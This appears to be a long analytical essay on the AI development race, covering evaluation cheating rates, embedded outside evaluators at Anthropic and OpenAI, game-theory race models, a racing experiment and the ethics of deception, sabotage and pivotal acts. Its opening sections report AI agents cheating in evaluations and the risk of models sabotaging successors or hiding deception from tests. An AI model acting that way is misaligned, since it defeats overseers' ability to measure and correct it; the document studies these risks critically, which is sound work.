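Nobody knows how to convert a cheating rate into a chance of catastrophe. A company whose agents cheat in 4% of runs is not necessarily four times as likely to lose control of a superintelligence as one whose agents cheat in 1%. That risk depends on how a model would behave in rare situations with very high stakes, and ordinary tasks include few of those.

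The models that matter most also don't exist yet. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. According to CyberScoop, a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability, and the researchers suspect that training methods are responsible. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that progress alone does not make cheating more common. But more capable models could still do more harm if they cheated at the same rate.

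Tests of a finished model miss other dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise long before release, while a company is using a model internally and the model might sabotage its successor. These risks also depend on whether the company monitors all its models and how it responds to problems it finds. The Hugging Face incident happened during development, so a check just before release could not have caught it.

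OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) likewise describes its use of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and explains where each falls short. Using several imperfect measures helps as long as they do not all fail for the same reason.

No test of a model shows how its developer will behave near the end of a race, when the pressure is greatest. A company that delays a model by six weeks when it has a comfortable lead may not do so when a rival is two weeks behind. Rivals may also disagree about who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues describe assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and frequently wrong, so a developer might cut corners to stay ahead of a rival that is not close.

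### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can reduce these errors if they see enough of a company's work and have no stake in its success. A few now work inside the leading developers.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks and access much like that of its own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help competitors or malicious users. Evaluators can see this evidence and publish their conclusions. They should hold no equity in the company. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive information.

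The first results show how much the power to redact matters. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. That is a good reason if one worries about racing, but readers must largely take METR's word for its conclusions. METR is at least allowed to say when redactions have affected the evidence for its findings.

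METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 2026 was low. But METR disagreed with the company on one important point, because it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and added that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

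The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny, and according to the private report, its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. Still, a reader of the public version would have been too confident that the company was below the threshold. Nobody else would have known this if outsiders had not read both versions.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, names four assessors, each working within an agreed scope: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors. Apollo has the right to explain publicly the conditions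 and limits it worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

Sam Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise, but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to let them in.

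A company's control over scope can matter as much as its control over publication. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI set the dates that METR and its partner could examine. Earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat were out of scope. A rival would need to know about those plans to judge how safe OpenAI is now. METR also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions.

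Evaluators in its own offices can tell a developer only part of what it needs to know to decide whether to race. In the earlier calculation, perfect knowledge of its own risk raised the corrected margin only from 2 points to 2.8. The developer also needs comparable evidence about its rivals, which it can't collect itself. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a step toward providing it, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Comparisons also require tests that others can repeat. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says these matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

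METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is unusually well placed to compare them. It could publish a verdict on whether either is clearly safer without revealing the confidential evidence behind it. Both companies would have to agree to the comparison in advance, each accepting that it might come out worse. A developer that intends to race because it believes it is safer has little excuse for refusing the comparison.

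## Predicting how rivals will respond

In the two-outcome example, a rival was certain to race and win if the developer held back. But real rivals watch each other and adjust. Suppose a developer's advisers put the chance that its main rival will race at 70%. That figure could be the average of 90% if the developer races and 50% if it holds back. A developer that uses 70% for both options ignores how its own decision would change the rival's behaviour.

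Economists and political scientists study such choices with game theory, which covers decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Their models of the AI race differ on whether the fear of catastrophe restrains racers, mostly because they use different assumptions about what a rival does when its competitor waits.

### The original race model

Much of this work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

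A team gets a utility of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures the teams' enmity. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose all teams know each other's capabilities, and the best team leads the second by Δ. To draw level, the second team would have to cut its safety to Δ below the leader's. It would then get s − Δ from winning, where s is the leader's safety, compared with (1 − e)s from losing. These are equal when

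s = Δ/e.

The leader can take more precautions if its lead is large or enmity is low. At a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, it takes only a fifth of the possible precautions.

The table applies the model's formulas with μ = 1, an illustrative value, and shows the chance of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
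| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams makes disaster more likely, and in most cases so does having more teams. Surprisingly, information about the teams' capabilities also raises the risk, because a team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate, and a leader that knows the second team is close also cuts safety. Outside evaluators who published how close the leading developers were could therefore do some harm, but the model gives no reason against publishing how safe those developers are.

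The risks are lower if skill matters more than corner-cutting. When μ is 2 instead of 1, two teams with an enmity of 1 have a 33% chance of disaster if each knows only its own capability, and a 42% chance if each also knows the other's.

The model does not let any team stay out of the race. It also excludes enmities above 1, so it does not cover anyone who would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

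### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simpler model, in which two countries each choose whether to race. They start from the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind and revise them in three steps. The table gives one country's payoffs, and the other's are the mirror image.

| Version | Neither races | Only we race | Only the rival races | Both race |
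|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 2. Racing is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 3. Winning brings less | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4. Cooperation brings more | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first version is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0). Both therefore race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

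The second version lowers the payoff when both race, because a race adds several largely separate dangers, including loss of control of AI, deliberate misuse of AI, a preventive war by the side that is falling behind, and a breakdown of nuclear deterrence. Solving alignment would remove only the danger of losing control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racing makes safety research less useful. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems, and discovering that a system is dangerous helps little if nobody is able to stop.

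The third version lowers the payoff from racing alone. A small lead may not be enough to dominate anyone, and rivals can shrink it by stealing the leader's model. Very fast progress could produce a large lead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI.

In the third version, racing ties with holding back if the rival holds back (3 against 3) and is better if the rival races (1 against 0). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance, where an option is better whatever the rival does. Racing is still weakly dominant, meaning never worse and sometimes better. If the rival's chance of racing is fixed at any level above zero, a country that maximizes expected utility should race.

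Only the fourth version changes this, because joint safety research and agreed rules raise the payoff from mutual restraint to 5. Holding back is now better if the rival also holds back. This is a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that a prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, while a stag hunt has two, one in which both players cooperate and one in which neither does. Both hunters prefer the stag, but each needs to be confident that the other will hunt it too.

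Katzke and Futerman (2025) had reached a similar conclusion, using the term "trust dilemma". They argue that the usual reasons for a race to superintelligence, that it would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first, also imply that the race would be extremely dangerous.

### What the decision rules recommend

Maximin favours racing even in the stag hunt. If a country treats the rival's two choices as the possible states of the world, the worst result of racing is 1 and the worst result of holding back is 0. The same is true in the third version. If both countries reason this way, both race, and each gets 1 when it could have had 5.

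The other rules depend on the sizes of the payoffs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers not to put much weight on anything but the order of their payoffs, so the figures below are only illustrative. In the fourth version, a country that maximizes expected utility should hold back if the rival's chance of racing is below 67%. Under Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², the limit falls to 42%, because the rule gives extra weight to worse outcomes, which counts mostly against being the only one to hold back. Minimax regret favours racing in the third version but holding back in the fourth, where racing could turn out 2 points worse than the alternative and holding back only 1.

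These results all assume that holding back while a rival races (0) is worse than racing against it (1 or 2). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are not sure of this, because human extinction may be much worse than a rival's domination, in which case racing against a rival could be the worst outcome. If the outcome where both race were worth −1 in the fourth version, holding back would be strictly dominant and maximin would favour it too.

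A developer concerned only with preventing catastrophe can't simply adopt a country's payoffs here. If its safety margin is below the break-even margin, it should prefer letting a rival race alone to racing against that rival.

### When the rival's choice depends on ours

Dominance arguments also assume that our choice doesn't affect the rival's. This is reasonable if both sides choose once, at the same moment and in secret. But an AI race takes years, and each side can see much of what the other is doing.

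Whether the developer should race can depend on whether its choice affects the rival's. If the advisers' 70% chance that the rival races is the same whatever the developer does, then with the fourth version's payoffs, racing has an expected utility of 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6 and holding back has 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, so the developer should race. If the chance is instead 90% when the developer races and 50% when it holds back, racing has an expected utility of 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 and holding back has 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so the developer should hold back.

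Holding back can be the better choice even in the prisoner's dilemma if it makes the rival much less likely to race. If the rival is 90% likely to race when we do, racing is worth 2.2. Holding back is worth more if it lowers the rival's chance of racing below about 27%. In the second, third and fourth versions the corresponding limits are about 57%, 60% and 76%.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two reasons to expect some response from rivals. First, racing may convince a rival that it must race to avoid being dominated, or that mutual restraint is impossible. Second, a country that is not racing can discourage its rival from racing in other ways, such as by offering an agreement. They do not estimate how strong the response would be. Companies may respond differently from states, since a company that slows down may lose customers and staff to competitors that do not.

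### A catastrophe that drops out of the calculation

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the danger would not stop everyone from racing, however large it became, because a catastrophe that hits all the racers equally has no effect on whether each prefers to go first.

In Tan's model, two players compete to deploy AGI. Let V be the value of success, I the cost of deploying, π the chance that the AI is safe, D each player's loss in a catastrophe, and S the loser's share of the prize. The player who deploys gets

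(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the other gets

SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect which is better. Going first is better if V is above I / [(1 − 2S)π], but deploying has a positive expected value only if V is above [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π]. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where a player deploys even though it expects a loss.

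Suppose, for illustration, that the AI is 80% likely to be safe, deployment costs 10, and the winner takes everything. Going first is then better if success is worth more than 12.5. If each player would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, deployment is worthwhile in itself only if success is worth more than 262.5. If each would lose 10,000, that threshold rises to about 2,500, but the players still deploy once success is worth more than 12.5. Tan points out that a nuclear standoff is different because a country that does not strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war does discourage a first strike.

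The algebra is right, but it depends on strong assumptions. The most important is that if one player waits, the other deploys. Even a small chance that the rival would wait too makes the size of the catastrophe matter again. If that chance is 10%, and neither player gains or loses anything when both wait, the value at which a player deploys rises from 12.5 to 37.5 for a catastrophic loss of 1,000, and to 262.5 for a loss of 10,000.

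Tan also assumes that the AI is equally safe whoever deploys it, and that a catastrophe is equally bad for both players. Safety in Tan's model improves with time spent on research, but the players compare deploying with following at a single moment. They therefore never consider the benefit of another year of safety work, which is the main reason to slow down.

#### When one developer is safer

The cancellation does not survive a difference in safety. In a winner-takes-all race, Tan finds that a player's gain from going first becomes

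π(own) × V − I + D × [π(own) − π(rival)].

The last term, which Tan calls the saviour premium, is the safety margin multiplied by the size of the catastrophe. If the developer's AI is 90% likely to be safe, the rival's is 80% likely, and the catastrophe's size is 1,000, the premium is 100. That is ten times the cost of deployment, so the developer would go first even if it gained nothing from success.

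With the two figures swapped, the premium is −100, and the developer should let its rival go first unless success is worth more than 137.5. A larger catastrophe therefore strengthens whichever conclusion the safety margin supports. The developer that most fears catastrophe can thus race hardest, and if it has overestimated its own safety, that fear pushes it toward the wrong choice. The formula also omits the acceleration cost, which the developer must subtract from its margin.

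### When a large risk restrains both sides

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND. In their model, two countries choose simultaneously between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI, and the AGI will be more dangerous if that country accelerated. If the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived downside of accelerating, both countries tend to accelerate. If the downside is larger, they may still accelerate, but mutual restraint becomes more stable.

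A similar example shows why both results are possible at once. Suppose being first is worth 100 more than being second. Two countries with the same strategy are equally likely to be first, and a country that accelerates alone has an 80% chance. An AGI from an accelerated programme does expected damage of K to each country.

- If the rival is cautious, accelerating raises our chance of being first by 30 percentage points, worth 30, but creates an 80% chance of the dangerous kind of AGI. Restraint is better if K is above 37.5.
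- If the rival accelerates, accelerating is again worth 30, but the chance of the dangerous kind rises only from 80% to 100%. Restraint is better only if K is above 150.

When K is between 37.5 and 150, the countries are in a stag hunt. Each prefers to hold back if the other holds back and to accelerate if the other accelerates.

This also explains most of the disagreement with Tan. Once a rival is committed to accelerating, most of the danger exists whatever the developer does, so fear of it has little effect on the decision. Tan draws the same distinction, saying that the RAND model covers the decision before a race begins, while his own covers a race under way, with a rival that accelerates by default. A developer therefore has to judge which stage it is in, and treating the race as lost too early would give up the chance of restraint. Root (2026), another RAND author, uses a different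 list of options and gets a bleaker result. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, he models a one-off game between the United States and China, and the two end up sabotaging each other.

### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies instead of countries. Each company divides limited resources between safety and speed, and more speed makes it more likely to be first. As the number of companies grows, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical number of companies, reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the company that reaches it, yet all of them continue to race.

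UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work, quotes Dziuda's explanation: "Because other firms are racing." A company suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it caused it, so it may as well try to win. Suppose AGI has an 80% chance of bringing its developer 100 and a 20% chance of a catastrophe that costs every company 500. Reaching AGI is worth 80 − 100 = −20 to a company, but letting another company reach it is worth −100. Tan's reasoning is the same, and both arguments would fail if staying out made it less likely that anyone reached AGI.

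Giving companies more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on safety also depends on the number of companies. More resources make the result more dangerous in a crowded race, but can make it safer when there are few companies, because they spend some of the extra on safety. Restricting access to computing power could therefore increase the danger in a race between two or three developers.

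A safety-focused developer that enters the race adds one more competitor. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can improve outcomes in some circumstances, partly by leading private companies to be more careful. The public project helps because it puts safety before speed, so a private developer that is racing can't count on having the same effect. A developer that followed the leaders at a distance would be more like the public project.

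Their most useful result for a developer is that one company's credible commitment to go slower leads its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. The commitment reduces the pressure on competitors, so it works even if they are not altruistic, provided they believe it.

### An experiment on falling behind

Evidence on how people behave in such races is scarce. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an online experiment in which pairs of people played rival technology companies. In each round, both chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

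Only players who won or tied risked a setback, which wiped out their earnings from the game. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, with a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers recruited 471 people and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants | Unsafe choices after the first round |
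|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

The researchers had predicted that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They found practically no difference (Cohen's d, which measures a gap in standard deviations, was −0.03). A separate test of people's willingness to gamble also didn't predict how they played. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe more often than the others, with a d of 0.34 against the 60% group and 0.32 against the 90% group. The payoffs may explain this small to moderate difference. In a game of average length, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 27 each if the maximum risk is 60% and 7 if it is 90%, but 61 if it is 10%, which is slightly more than they would earn by both playing Safe.

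The main findings come from unplanned analyses. People were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. Among players who had chosen Safe in the previous round, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in that round (p = 0.002). In a model that allows for differences between pairs, the ratio is about 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent imitation may therefore come from pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks.

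The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Being one step further ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe, but only when both players had just chosen Safe. That result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant in a version of the model that leaves out each player's first choice (p = 0.113). Players who had just chosen Unsafe were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again if they were ahead.

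The experiment resembles an AI race because speed brings an advantage and each side sees what the other did. But its participants risked only their own small winnings, while an AI developer risks other people's lives. The participants also could not talk, make promises or leave the race. The results modestly support the idea that unsafe choices provoke more unsafe choices, but they give little guidance on how often real developers would make them.

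### Making restraint believable

If rivals do respond, a developer that holds back needs them to notice and to believe that it will keep holding back. They have little reason to believe a promise that it could break without consequence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore emphasize verification, which shows whether others are keeping an agreement, and enforcement, which penalizes breaking it. In their prisoner's dilemma, a penalty of more than 1 for racing would turn the game into a stag hunt, and a penalty of more than 2 would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did.

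Tan is sceptical of voluntary pauses because they leave the payoffs unchanged, and proposes two ways to change them. First, a developer could post a large sum before deploying AGI and forfeit it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. To remove the suicide region, the sum would have to be twice each player's loss in a catastrophe. Nobody could pay that if the catastrophe were extinction, but a smaller sum would still help. Second, the winner could share the prize with the loser. In the earlier illustration, where the loss in a catastrophe is 1,000, the loser would need about 49% of the prize, and this share approaches half as the catastrophe gets worse.

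*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a similar pledge to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Companies promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI, which makes losing less bad for them and so lowers their effective enmity. Suppose two companies with an enmity of 1 each pledge half their profits to causes they value 60% as much as keeping the money. With μ = 1 and capabilities known to all, the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 49%. Each company's expected utility rises from 0.17 to 0.28, so both have a selfish reason to sign.

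The windfall pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no company has to give up profits alone. A developer could use the same condition for a slowdown, promising to pause if named rivals do. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with extremely powerful AI might be able to obstruct the courts meant to enforce its windfall pledge, and a promise to pause has the same problem.

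Verification can also backfire near the end of a race. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm a race while both sides are far from AGI, because each can see that it has time. But a player that sees its rival about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system. Armstrong and colleagues similarly found that rivals' knowledge of each other's capabilities can increase the danger. Tan therefore wants to combine monitoring with a shared prize. A developer should try to arrange both while no one is close to winning, and choose signals that show its restraint without revealing how near it is to AGI. Pausing a large training run under outside inspection might do this.

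Public statements are also signals. A developer that says it must race because its rivals will never stop also tells them that it will not stop. In a stag hunt, that is enough to make racing the rivals' best reply, even if they would have preferred to hold back.

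## Deciding which means are permissible

A developer that decides to race must also decide what it may do to win. Hiring good researchers and buying computing power are ordinary competition. Four kinds of act are extreme means:

- deceiving the public or regulators, for example about how dangerous a model is
- sabotaging a rival's work
- attacking a rival preventively, before it has attacked anyone
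- seizing enough power to stop everyone else from building advanced AI

Whether a means is extreme depends on the kind of act it is, whatever harm results. Lying to a regulator is therefore more extreme than ordinary competition, even though the lie may hurt nobody and competition can put everyone at risk. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk, Sven Ove Hansson compares throwing a brick at someone from a high building with throwing it down without checking whether anyone is below. Both are wrong, but Hansson doubts that calculating probabilities can express the difference between them.

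### What the four rules allow

All numbers in the worked examples below are illustrative. Suppose that in the two-outcome example, sabotaging its rivals would raise a racing developer's chance of winning from 40% to 50%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 18% to

0.5 × 12% + 0.5 × 22% = 17%.

Let Δ be this fall in the chance of catastrophe, G the gap in utility between a good future and a catastrophe, and k the moral cost of the sabotage. A developer that maximizes expected utility should sabotage its rivals if

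ΔG > k.

If G has no limit, a large enough G outweighs any finite moral cost, however small Δ is. Suppose the sabotage would kill 1,000 people and the developer measures everything in lives. With 8 billion lives at stake, it should go ahead if this cuts extinction risk by more than 1 in 8 million. If it also counts 10¹⁶ future people, the threshold falls to 1 in 10 trillion. Nobody can measure such small effects, so a developer could justify almost anything by believing that it helps slightly.

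A ceiling on utility limits this but does not remove it. Suppose a catastrophe has a utility of 0, no future can have more than 100, and the sabotage carries a moral penalty of 2. The sabotage must then cut the risk by more than 2 percentage points, and even that may not be enough if the future it protects falls short of 100. The ceiling can also make wrongdoing seem less serious. Under the earlier bounded curve, a harm that lowered the value of a flourishing future from 1,000,000 to 999,000 would barely change its utility. A developer that wants its wrongs to count must therefore subtract the penalty after applying the curve.

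More cautious rules can permit more extreme means. In the earlier tyranny example, a developer that held back faced a 20% chance of lasting tyranny under a rival (utility −50) and a 5% chance of catastrophe (utility 0). Suppose it is too late to race, but sabotage could still stop the rival, at the risk of starting a war that ends in extinction. Each percentage point that sabotage takes off the chance of tyranny is added to the chance of catastrophe. The table shows how morally bad sabotage could be before each rule would forbid it.

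| Rule | Sabotage halves the chance of tyranny | Sabotage removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 5 | 10 |
| Risk-weighted utility, with r(p) = p² | 8.5 | 18 |
| Maximin | 0 | 50 |

Even though sabotage makes extinction three to five times as likely, Buchak's rule permits it at a higher moral penalty than expected utility does, because the worst outcome here is tyranny. Maximin rejects sabotage that only halves the chance of tyranny, because the worst case is then tyranny plus the wrong of the sabotage. But if sabotage is certain to prevent tyranny, maximin permits it at any moral penalty below 50, however unlikely tyranny would otherwise have been. If the developer considered tyranny better than extinction, all three rules would reject this sabotage.

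None of the four rules contains a prohibition, and giving forbidden acts a utility of minus infinity would not add a workable one. Any chance of an infinite loss makes the expected loss infinite, so an act that is almost certainly permissible would score the same as one that is certainly forbidden, as Tarsney explains in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. The prohibition has to be a separate rule that limits which options the developer may compare.

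### Absolute prohibitions and merely risky acts

An absolute constraint forbids a kind of act whatever the consequences. Immanuel Kant thought breaking promises was forbidden in this way, and Elizabeth Anscombe thought the same of knowingly punishing the innocent. Such a constraint is easy to apply when a developer tells a regulator something it knows to be false, but much harder to apply when a safety report has a 5% chance of being seriously misleading.

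Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, pressed this difficulty against absolute constraints in general. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, sets out three possible answers and rejects them all:

- Forbid every act that has any chance of breaking the constraint. This rules out almost everything, since nearly any act might, for instance, break a promise one has forgotten.
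- Forbid only acts that are certain to break it. Almost nothing is certain, so the constraint would hardly ever apply.
- Forbid acts whose chance of breaking it is above some threshold. Two acts can then be permissible separately but forbidden together.

Jackson and Smith's example of the last problem has two skiers, each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save each group is to shoot the skier endangering it. Killing a deliberate attacker is permissible, but killing someone who endangers others by accident is not, and nobody knows whether either skier is acting deliberately. Suppose each skier has an independent 8% chance of being innocent, and shooting is permissible only if the chance of killing an innocent person is below 10%. Shooting either skier is then permissible, but shooting both is not, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1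 − 0.92², or about 15%. Similarly, a developer could publish 20 statements, each with an independent 5% chance of misleading the public. Each statement would fall below the 10% threshold, but there would be a 64% chance that at least one was misleading.

Tarsney defends a threshold and tries to show that it need not be arbitrary. Suppose someone has tickets for a game this afternoon but may have promised to help a friend paint a house. If they believe in an absolute duty to keep promises, the outcomes from best to worst are keeping a promise, going to the game without having promised, painting without having promised, and breaking a promise. Painting stochastically dominates going to the game if the chance of a promise is at least 50%, but not if it is lower. At or above 50%, painting is at least as likely to do as well as or better than any given outcome on the list, and for some outcomes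 it is more likely. If the person is also unsure whether the game will be any good, the threshold can fall, to 40% in one of Tarsney's examples.

A threshold of 50% is far too lenient for serious wrongs. Tarsney agrees that it seems implausible for a judge to ignore a 49% chance of punishing an innocent person, and leaves room for stricter principles. In the skiers case, Tarsney would assess each choice separately. Oddly, this means that one may kill both skiers with a single bullet only if one could also have shot them one at a time. Assessing choices separately would also encourage a developer to divide a dangerous plan into small steps. Applying the limit to the whole plan is safer, though someone must then decide where a plan begins and ends.

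Another possibility is the doctrine of double effect, which forbids only harm that people intend and allows some harm that they foresee as a side effect of pursuing a good enough end. Many people use it to distinguish bombing civilians from bombing a military target near them. The doctrine seems to help with uncertainty because people know their intentions better than the results of their acts. Huemer replies that this leaves another uncertainty, because one may intend to harm somebody without knowing whether that person is innocent. For a developer, the doctrine would forbid an attack meant to kill innocent people, but it might allow racing, since nobody who races intends a catastrophe.

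The problem of risky acts is a weak objection to prohibiting extreme means, because people who deceive regulators or sabotage rivals usually know that they are doing so. It is a much more serious objection to a constraint on racing itself, because racing may or may not kill anyone.

### Constraints that give way when enough is at stake

Many people find absolute constraints too rigid and would lie, or even kill, to save a whole city. On their view, a constraint holds until breaking it would do enough good. This threshold concerns how much good the act would do, whereas the threshold for the skiers concerns the chance that the act is wrong.

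*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) describes a problem for constraints that allow exceptions. If some amount of good can justify a small risk of violating a duty, a larger amount seems to justify a larger risk. The stakes in AI are so large that a constraint with a threshold could give way almost immediately. Suppose a developer may deceive a regulator only if this saves at least a million lives in expectation. With 8 billion lives at stake, it may lie whenever it thinks doing so cuts the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 8,000. If it counts 10¹⁶ future people, a reduction of 1 in 10 billion is enough, so the constraint would almost never stop a developer that believed in racing.

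A stricter version would allow the act only if disaster were nearly certain without it and the act were very likely to prevent that disaster. Someone who lies to a murderer about where a victim is hiding may meet that test. The sabotage in the two-outcome example falls far short of it. The sabotage lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, so 99 times out of 100 the developer would have done wrong without changing whether a catastrophe happened.

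### Rules for people who cannot trust their own judgement

People who care only about consequences also have a reason to accept prohibitions. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders argues for rules that would still work if the person following them were biased, misinformed or manipulated. Saunders worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years and sometimes imagined having been a physicist on the Manhattan Project. Joining the project and dropping the atomic bomb on Japan could both be plausibly justified by their consequences. Saunders therefore prefers to ask which rules would be good for everyone in a similar position to adopt.

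Suppose an extreme act would do more good than harm in 1 situation in 50. A developer's leaders recognize 90% of these situations, but under the pressure of a race they also see a justification in 10% of the others. In 1,000 situations they will act 116 times, 18 rightly and 98 wrongly. A rule against such acts does better than case-by-case judgment unless the average justified act does more than about five times as much good as the average unjustified act does harm.

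The rule helps only if the leaders follow it even when breaking it seems justified, because breaking it seems justified to them in all 116 cases. They may object that preventing extinction is worth far more than five times the harm of a mistake. That might be true when the mistake is a lie, but a mistaken attack or seizure of power could itself cause extinction, so the harm of those mistakes grows with the stakes.

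### Pivotal acts

The most ambitious of the extreme means is what some AI safety researchers call a pivotal act, a single act large enough to move humanity from a dangerous path to a safer one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, argues that such an act would have to be drastic, because an AI too weak to be dangerous could not stop every other group from building a deadly one a year later. His example of a strong enough act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that train and run AI systems.

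Andrew Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, agrees that no weak act would be enough, but concludes that no single institution should attempt a strong one. A laboratory that planned such an act would frighten its competitors, who might rush to carry out their own version first for fear that the laboratory would destroy the world by mistake. It would also have to employ people willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders, and its chief executive would have reason to wonder whether those people might turn on the company too.

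Critch's first objection applies before anyone has acted. Suppose the sabotage in the two-outcome example would lower the chance of catastrophe from 18% to 17%, but rivals suspect the plan and hurry, which adds one percentage point of risk whoever wins. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.5 × 13% + 0.5 × 23% = 18%, which cancels the gain. Planning to sabotage only as a last resort doesn't avoid this, because rivals would fear that plan too.

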